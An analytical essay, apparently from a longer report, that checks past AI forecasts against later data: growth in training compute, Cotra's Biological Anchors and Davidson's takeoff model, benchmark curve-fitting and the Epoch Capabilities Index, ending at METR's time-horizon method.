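Training compute later grew much more slowly than the 2018 trend, whose doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of nearly twelvefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling time of 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds, Epoch AI had found growth of about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. Over nine years, the difference between twelvefold and fivefold annual growth compounds to a factor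 of more than a thousand.

The fast growth was real for a while, but it had stopped by about the time OpenAI described it in May 2018. Epoch AI's table lists AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in September 2012 and Google's translation system GNMT at 6.6 × 10²¹ in September 2016, which is a doubling every 3.5 months for four years. The largest run in the table up to OpenAI's post was only about 30% bigger than GNMT. The table also lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, some 230 times less than OpenAI's figure. If OpenAI's figure is right, the slowdown was even sharper, because GPT-3 used only twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years later.

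### Why the early rate could not last

In its post, OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But on those figures, at tenfold growth a year and constant prices, $5 million becomes $1 trillion in a little over five years. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the growth would soon become too expensive.

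Lohn and Musser worked out the argument by pricing computation at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, and estimating what a model on the trend line would cost. The cost would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory, in October 2022. By October 2024 it would take a larger share of the economy than the Apollo programme did each year, and by June 2026 it would exceed the GDP of the United States. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027.

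They separately estimated that about 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year, which was probably too high. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every processor in those data centres for three years. If the supply were ten times larger than they estimated, the date would be only one year later.

They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already, since GPT-3 was below the line. But their forecast was only an upper limit, and they offered no doubling time to replace 3.4 months. They were also too doubtful about engineering. They described coordinating many processors as arguably the main obstacle to larger models and cited experts who questioned whether developers could go much beyond GPT-3, but Grok 4 later used about 1,600 times as much computation.

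Most of that growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, that implies growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold. Lohn and Musser's argument also applies at this rate, but later, because costs that grow 3.5-fold a year still rise a thousandfold in five and a half years.

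### From computing power to ability

None of this tests whether a given amount of computation produces human-level ability. Moravec wrote that computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. Kurzweil separated hardware from intelligence more carefully and acknowledged on Edge that the software was the more controversial part. His timeline, as published in Computerwoche, puts affordable brain-level hardware in 2020, simulation of an entire brain in 2025 and machine intelligence equal to a human's in 2030.

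By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, renting equivalent hardware had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker by about 2009, and by 2015 it cost a thirtieth as much as the worker. Grace treated this as an early test of the link between hardware and AI progress, and wrote that if hardware mattered far more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

*On AI and Compute* describes a milestone, proposed by Carey, that a project would reach by using as much computation as a human brain does in 18 years. An AI could then match an 18-year-old, provided its algorithms were as good as the brain's. At Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, 18 years comes to 5.7 × 10²² operations, and GPT-3 used about five times that many in 2020. At Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, it comes to 5.7 × 10²⁴, which GPT-4 exceeded in 2023. Neither model could do everything an 18-year-old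 can. Either the brain estimates were too low or the algorithms were worse than the brain's, and the compute figures don't show which.

AI models can also become more capable without a larger training run. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a company statement discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Grok 3 had already used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in February 2025. A forecast based on physical compute alone would miss such progress, so later forecasters turned to effective compute.

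Kurzweil's date for human-level AI could therefore turn out to be right even though his hardware date was wrong. If such a system appears by 2030, it will probably run in a large data centre, years before $1,000 buys the computing power he thought it needed.

Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec gave a probability interval, and OpenAI gave none for future growth, so their forecasts can be graded only on accuracy. Moravec's "2020s" is the closest any of them came to stating a range.

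| Extrapolation | Doubling time assumed | Doubling time realised | Outcome and stated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998), computation per dollar | about 1.8 years, implied by a 2025 date | 1.7 years | inside "the 2020s" on chip prices; no probability stated |
| Kurzweil (2005), computation per dollar | 10 to 12 months | 1.7 years | no interval; 11 to 15 years late on the current trend |
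| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | 3.4 months | 5.2 months | no interval; 4 to 6 orders of magnitude too high by December 2026 |

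## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020 and its successor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Biological Anchors, a forecast that also compares AI with the brain. Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, she included growth in training spending and algorithmic efficiency, and she gave probabilities. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, had asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Her median answer was 2050, for a "transformative" model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

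### From anchors to a date

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) sets out her six estimates of the requirement, which she called anchors:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
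| Short horizon | Brain-like power, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15–20% |
| Genome | Brain-like power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like power, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like power, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15–20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

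The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Summaries differ on whether the short horizon had 15% and the long horizon 20%, or the reverse. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much on average as a nematode worm. She raised the lifetime estimate partly because machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

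The genome and horizon anchors estimate training computation by multiplying the operations a model performs per "subjective second" by the number of such seconds in its training. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Training takes more subjective seconds if the model has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or if the "effective horizon" is longer. The horizon is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a developer needs to tell whether a change to the model helped. Training with a horizon of 1,000 subjective seconds needs 1,000 times as much computation as training with a horizon of one. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

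To estimate how much computation developers could afford, Cotra multiplied spending by operations per dollar and by the gain from better algorithms. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the rates from Cotra's report. Spending on the largest training run would double every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025, and then every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

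Spending grows fourfold a year until 2025 and 1.4-fold a year after that, while operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow about 1.3-fold a year. Effective compute therefore grows about sevenfold a year until 2025 and 2.4-fold a year after that.

In the model, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that developers can afford the computation needed to train it by then. This probability was 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* also lists medians of 2090 for her conservative settings and 2040 for her aggressive ones.

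### Davidson's feedback loops

In Cotra's model, chips and algorithms improve at rates fixed in advance. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) makes those rates depend on how much companies invest in research. In his takeoff-speeds model, each doubling of the inputs to software research produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If the inputs grow 18% a year, efficiency grows about 23% a year (1.18^1.25 ≈ 1.23).

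Davidson also let AI contribute to research before it could do everything a person can. He assumed that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would take a ten-thousandth as much. In his model, once AI does part of the research, chips and algorithms improve faster, and investors spend more as they see the profits. The median time from 20% to 100% is three years, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A 10,000-fold gain in three years is about 22-fold a year, so growth in this model is superexponential.

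According to Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### The report card

Alexander graded both forecasts using figures that John Crox assembled in 2025, mostly from Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The table compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates, using Epoch AI's figures for training costs and chip prices.

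| Factor | Growth per year, Cotra | Growth per year, later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 until 2025, then 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute, in Alexander's comparison | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra's forecast of spending was close until 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost about $400 million to train, between her conservative forecast of $300 million and her best guess of $1 billion. Her forecast of how fast hardware would become cheaper was also close, but her starting price was too high. Hadshar quotes Cotra's corrections from 2022: newer chips did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the one she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third.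 Together these errors made computation look six to thirteen times too expensive, which delays the forecast by two to three years at 2.4-fold growth a year.

Longer training runs also increased physical compute, but neither model accounted for them. The largest error by far was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve about 30% a year, while a later estimate was 200%.

Crox's comparison looks worse for the forecasts, with 12-fold growth against an expected 2.5-fold. His 12 combines threefold algorithmic progress with roughly fourfold growth in physical compute, while Alexander's 10.7 uses 3.6-fold physical growth. (Alexander also gives 3.6 as the growth in *effective* compute that the forecasters expected, but the match is a coincidence.) Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold physical growth would raise Crox's total to 15. Crox's 2.5 describes only the default settings of Davidson's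 online model before AI attracts extra investment. In those settings, physical compute nearly doubles each year, algorithms improve 1.23-fold, and slow gains in chip efficiency make up the rest. Alexander's expected 3.6 covers both forecasters and is close to the average of 3.4 that Cotra's inputs give for 2020 to 2035. On a log scale, progress was 1.9 times as fast as expected by Alexander's figures and 2.7 times as fast by Crox's.

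The difference in growth rates compounds over the increase in compute that Cotra's model requires. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and Alexander puts the remaining increase at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, this takes 12/log₁₀ g years. That is 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth, or about 2042 and 2032 counting from 2020. Correcting only the algorithmic rate raises g to 8.3 and shortens the time to 13.1 years, so this one parameter accounts for most of the difference. Cotra's median is later than 2042 partly because growth in her model slows after 2025 and again when spending reaches its limit.

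But this example assumes that growth stays at 10.7-fold a year into the 2030s. Cotra expected sevenfold growth a year, so by 2025 her forecast of effective compute was about nine times too low, an error of only two and a half years at her later growth rate. Most of the difference in dates depends on growth after 2025, for which there is little data yet. The largest known training run has only about doubled since Grok 4 in July 2025, which is closer to the 1.9-fold yearly growth Cotra expected in physical compute than to the earlier fivefold. If physical compute follows her forecast and algorithms improve threefold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude will take until about 2034.

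### The ImageNet study

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and counted the training operations each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Across the six models, the requirement halved about every 16 months.

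In a passage that Alexander reprints, Cotra explained why she assumed slower progress than this. Researchers could optimise directly for ImageNet, but not for a transformative model that did not exist yet. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component, and that some readers would reasonably assume faster progress.

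| Estimate | Computation needed halves every | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020), ImageNet | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra (2020), transformative model | 24–42 months | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Epoch AI (2022), ImageNet | 9–10 months | 2.3- to 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, later estimate for leading models | 7.6 months | 3.0-fold |

The study's unadjusted rate would have shortened the example above from 21.6 years to 18. On a log scale, Cotra's adjustment caused about 30% of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the difference between the ImageNet result and progress in leading models caused the rest. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, compared with many at the frontier. Cotra slowed the rate because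 she expected progress on a general task to be slower than on a narrow one, and this made the error larger.

Better evidence arrived within two years. Davidson cited Epoch AI's ten-month figure in 2023 and thought language models were, if anything, improving faster. But his model started with a 1.23-fold yearly gain because it calculated the gain from growth in research inputs. Crox had to raise the growth of those inputs from 18% to 140% a year to make the model produce threefold progress.

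Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate than Cotra on the rate of algorithmic progress but less accurate on the other inputs. Hadshar put their 2022 forecasts into Cotra's model. They expected algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet to double every 1.6 years, but expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million and spending to double every 8.4 years after that. With their inputs, the model's median date moved to about 2090.

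### Criticisms and replies

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the results of Cotra's model came mostly from the assumption that Moore's law would continue. With no further improvement in hardware, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. An improvement of about three orders of magnitude raised this to 52%, and the full seven orders that Cotra assumed raised it to 78%. Defenders replied that this is about six percentage points per order of magnitude, as one should expect when the possible requirements span some twenty orders. That defence is sound on hardware. But the model's more important weakness turned out to be one that Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing, which was that its algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers.

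Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) objected that Cotra had used single values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve, instead of distributions that could change over time. In the twelve-orders example, if the algorithmic halving time could be 8, 16 or 32 months, covering the twelve orders of magnitude would take about 13, 18 or 22 years. A distribution over those values would have put more probability on early dates and shown how much the forecast depended on one little-researched number.

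Hobbhahn also reran the forecast with an algorithmic doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, a lower estimate of the computing power a transformative model needs, and different weights on the anchors, which moved the median to 2036. He pointed out that this is only the date when enough computing power becomes available, and guessed that developing such a model and seeing its economic effects could take up to four more years.

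Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the anchors. He doubted that anyone could infer how much computation a machine would need from the brain's computation, let alone evolution's, and he expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like model with a horizon of hours to days. The result therefore depends less on the extreme anchors, but the plausible one could still be wrong, and Alexander concedes that the average may have been good luck.

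AI has passed the lifetime anchor's median without becoming transformative, as it did with Carey's similar 18-year milestone. After six years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, GPT-6 Astra's training run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms, which is less than a hundredth of the next anchor's median. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach the medians for short, medium and long horizons in about 2029, 2031 and 2034. The short and long medians are five orders of magnitude apart, which is five years of growth at that rate and 13 at Cotra's, so the choice of anchor affects the date less when growth is faster.

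Yudkowsky's other prediction is harder to grade. Alexander argues that no shift large enough to invalidate the method has occurred, and that the reasoning models of 2024 only made an existing trend steeper. Critics answer that these models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because developers made them more capable by letting them compute for longer on each answer, which Cotra's training-based model leaves out. Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first. His general expectation of an earlier date now looks better than Cotra's median, but he gave no growth rate to test.

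A further suspicion is that correcting the algorithmic rate in 2020 would not have changed the published date much, because social pressure would have led Cotra, perhaps without any intent to deceive, to adjust other inputs until the answer looked respectable. The anchor weights and assumed horizons left room for such adjustments. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of them simply a faster algorithmic rate. In her defence, few studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, she explained her judgments openly, and most of her other measurable rates turned out close to the truth. The suspicion can't be tested now, but it would have been easier to rule out if she had fixed the inputs before seeing any dates.

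### The corrected date of 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers. But the corrected growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040, Crox's baseline, only as far as late 2034.

Crox also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. From this he inferred that full automation needs about 2 × 10³² operations, where Davidson had assumed 10³⁶. Together, the two changes gave a forecast of late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth as costs rose, and his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. The growth rates came from measurements, but the 2.5% was a judgment he described as hard to ground empirically. In his most aggressive scenario, AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December.

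The 2030 date therefore comes from rerunning the model with revised inputs, and it doesn't yet count as a success for the model. The rerun has the same advantage that Wright's law had in the cost backtests, where researchers supplied the actual production figures. It shows what the model would have forecast with better growth rates and a much lower compute requirement. So far, only the growth rates have been tested, not the compute requirement or the assumption that enough effective compute produces transformative AI.

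Cotra's probabilities imply an 80% interval from 2031 to some time after 2100. Transformative AI in 2030 would fall just outside that interval, but she gave an 8% chance of it arriving before 2030, so one early arrival would be only weak evidence that her probabilities were badly calibrated. Neither forecaster gave a probability interval for their central growth rate.

| Forecast of effective compute | Doubling time assumed | Doubling time realised | Outcome and stated interval |
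|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020), in Alexander's comparison | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | no interval for the rate; date still open, 80% interval from 2031 to after 2100 |
| Davidson (2023), in Crox's comparison | 9 months | 3.3 months | no interval for the rate; date still open |

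## Curves fitted to benchmark scores

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and nobody yet knows how much of it transformative AI would need. Forecasters can avoid that question by extrapolating trends in benchmark scores, which measure what models can do. But a score can't exceed 100%, and equal gains in score don't mean equal gains in ability.

### Why forecasters use S-curves

Suppose a model has ability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, both on the same scale. The usual formula for the score is

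score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score rises with ability. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of them, so the curve is steep. A mix of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler curve.

Solving the formula for ability gives

α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

The right-hand side is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log odds, wherever on the curve the model starts.

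| Rise in score | Percentage points gained | Log odds gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 0.71 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much added ability as going from 10% to 20%. If a benchmark's best score is 2% one year and 4% the next, a straight line gives a forecast of 12% four years after that, while an S-curve that assumes ability grows steadily gives 42%.

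Extrapolations from low scores are also the least reliable. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 2% means ten solved tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts change the log odds a lot. Sampling noise alone gives that 42% a range of about 12% to 80%, one standard error either side.

The formula also sets the range of scores at 0% to 100%, but guessing gives about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and faulty questions can make 100% impossible. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for most of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model that scored 40% had therefore reached 70% of the possible maximum. A forecaster who didn't know this would have placed models below the midpoint of the curve when they were well past it.

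### Two backtests

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) fitted curves that predict scores from training compute, using eleven model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen tested how well the curves extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year. The forecasts missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, by a mean of 6 percentage points, and missed scores on single tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection by a mean of 18 points.

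Errors on single tasks partly cancel out in an average. Single tasks also tend to have steeper curves, so a small error in predicted ability causes a large error in predicted score. For example, according to the figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model that improves from 145 to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should gain 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles with a steep curve. It should gain 10 points on WeirdML, another benchmark in the index, which has unusual machine-learning tasks and a gentler curve.

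*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods. Two fit an S-curve directly from training compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from compute or date to a general measure of ability, and then an S-curve from that measure to the score. One measure was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

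They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for the best models of their time, across six benchmarks.

| General measure of ability | From training compute | From release date |
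|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from a model's release date, which serves as a stand-in for both growing compute and improving algorithms. Release date works only for the best models, because developers also keep releasing small, cheap ones. When Pimpale and colleagues tested four predictors on all models, release date was the worst, with a typical error of 14.6 points.

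This backtest is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead. Few models set records, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be noise. The real forecasts used the method that predicts Elo from date and then score from Elo, because almost every leading model had an Elo rating, while developers had mostly stopped publishing training compute.

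### The forecasts for January 2026

Live forecasts published in February 2025 covered three benchmarks that test models as agents, which use tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding problems from real software projects, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts.

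Scores on such benchmarks depend heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62% with the best public setup. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple setups and for the best public results, predicting 54% and 87% respectively on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026.

To grade a forecasting survey, Epoch AI collected the best public scores as of the end of 2025. These scores can test only the second kind of forecast. RE-Bench had no forecast of that kind, so the table uses the one for simple setups, which makes the comparison looser.

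| Benchmark | Before the forecast | Forecast, January 2026 | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 6 points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. Measured in log odds, scores rose about two thirds as fast as forecast on SWE-bench Verified and about 1.7 times as fast on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, although the actual score covers only five of the seven problems.

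Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. That could explain Cybench and RE-Bench, but not SWE-bench Verified. All three forecasts used the same line to predict Elo from date, so an error in that line would have pushed them all in the same direction. At least one of the errors must therefore have come from converting Elo to a benchmark score.

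One possible reason for the error is that the curve was fitted with a ceiling of 100%, as if models could eventually solve every SWE-bench problem. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. If the real ceiling was 92.5%, reaching 87% of it would give a score of 80.5%, almost exactly the actual result. This overstates the effect somewhat, because a curve fitted with a lower ceiling would also have been steeper. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems capped scores at 80%, but even a ceiling above 90% would slow the rise before models reached it.

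They gave no intervals for the January scores, only for the dates at which models would reach certain levels. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The score of 80.9% at the end of 2025 is consistent with that interval but doesn't show when models would reach 90%. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 1.13. Unless an earlier model passed 1 before August 2025, the outcome was inside the interval and about a year ahead of the central date. This is weak evidence for the forecast because the interval spans almost eight years.

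### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A forecast from a single benchmark becomes useless once the benchmark is saturated. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the loss of precision with a simple model of FrontierMath's hardest tier, in which a score of 50% determines an AI system's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then fitted the S-curve formula above by finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute.

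For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one, so the hard one is 2.2 units more difficult. If a new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 2.2 units above the old model's, even if nobody ran it on the easy benchmark. Researchers can keep adding harder benchmarks in this way, so the scale has no ceiling.

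The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Joining benchmarks adds a new source of error, called linking error. If the old model in the example should have scored 12% on the hard benchmark instead of 10%, the gap between the benchmarks shrinks by 0.2 units. Every model tested only on the hard benchmark then moves down by 0.2 relative to the old one, which is more than four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. More data on the new models won't remove the error, because it comes from the few models tested on both benchmarks. It can also look like a real speed-up or slowdown, since it shifts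 a whole generation of models at once. Each link in a chain of benchmarks adds its own error, and these errors accumulate much as yearly shocks do in a random walk.

In practice, links between benchmarks depend on more than one model, but the newest benchmarks are weakly connected to the others. Most models score close to zero on these newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty.

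A single scale also hides differences between types of ability. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected from its general ability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Even a perfect forecast of general ability can therefore be wrong about a particular benchmark. This fits Owen's finding that averages are easier to predict than single tasks. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating from a benchmark's own scores may sometimes work better.

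### The trend of 0.55 units a year

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models had grown by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend to October 2028 gave an ability of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They translated that ability into a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

They also ran a hindcast from September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as a hard test because it was just before the first reasoning models. The line was slightly too low over the following year. Their rate of 0.55 units a year averages over the acceleration that those models brought. In a separate fit with a break in April 2024, growth after the break was 0.69 units a year.

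The ECI uses the same basic method with different units, so its later values can test the forecast. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. Converted this way, the scores for GPT-4, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 are within 1.5 points of their ECI values. The forecast of 0.55 units a year becomes 13 ECI points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16.

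Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The extended line gives 161 for that month. The record rose about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5, which is within the forecast's stated interval. Epoch AI's slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models is even closer to the forecast, but it is a weaker test because it includes models that Ho and colleagues used in their fit.

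The gain over the next few months was larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The line gives about 167 for that month, so the record was roughly seven months ahead of it. Growth since GPT-5 had averaged about 19 points a year, above the interval. The record was also at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval from September, which was 164 to 174.

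Some of that gain may come from a change in the index. On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the reasons were better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the new method can stretch or compress the scale above them.

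The method matters most at the top of the scale. The new statistical model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. In the S-curve formula with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% puts an AI model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 22 points above. The full fit also uses the AI model's other scores and allows for noise, so the real effect is smaller. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement value affects the results. Combining benchmarks therefore doesn't completely remove the problem of saturation, because nearly perfect scores on old benchmarks remain in the fit.

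Epoch AI re-estimates older scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as new results come in. Grading an ECI forecast fairly therefore requires either keeping a copy of the data behind it or recomputing the scores of old and new models with the same version of the index.

| Forecast | Rate assumed | Rate realised | Outcome and stated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 25 points in about a year | 19 points | 6 points too high; no interval for the score |
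| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench | 31 points in about a year | 47 points | 16 points too low; no interval for the score |
| Pimpale and colleagues, RE-Bench | 0.12 in about a year | 0.52 | 0.40 too low; date of reaching 1 probably inside the 95% interval |
| Ho and colleagues, general ability | 13 ECI points a year | 15 to June 2026; 19 to November 2026, partly on the revised scale | inside the 95% interval for the rate in June, above it in November; 2028 forecast still open |

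## METR's seven-month doubling time

Unlike a benchmark score, METR's time horizon has no ceiling, and it is measured in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the test. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it made a forecast by extending that trend to tasks that take a person a month.

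### From human times to a doubling time

METR measured task length because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with carrying out any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

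Each AI agent then attempts every task about eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Similar tasks count for less, so that four variants of one problem have the weight of two separate problems. METR then fits its logistic curve to each agent's results. Solving that curve for the task length t at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives the formula in a methods note by METR (2026):

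t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

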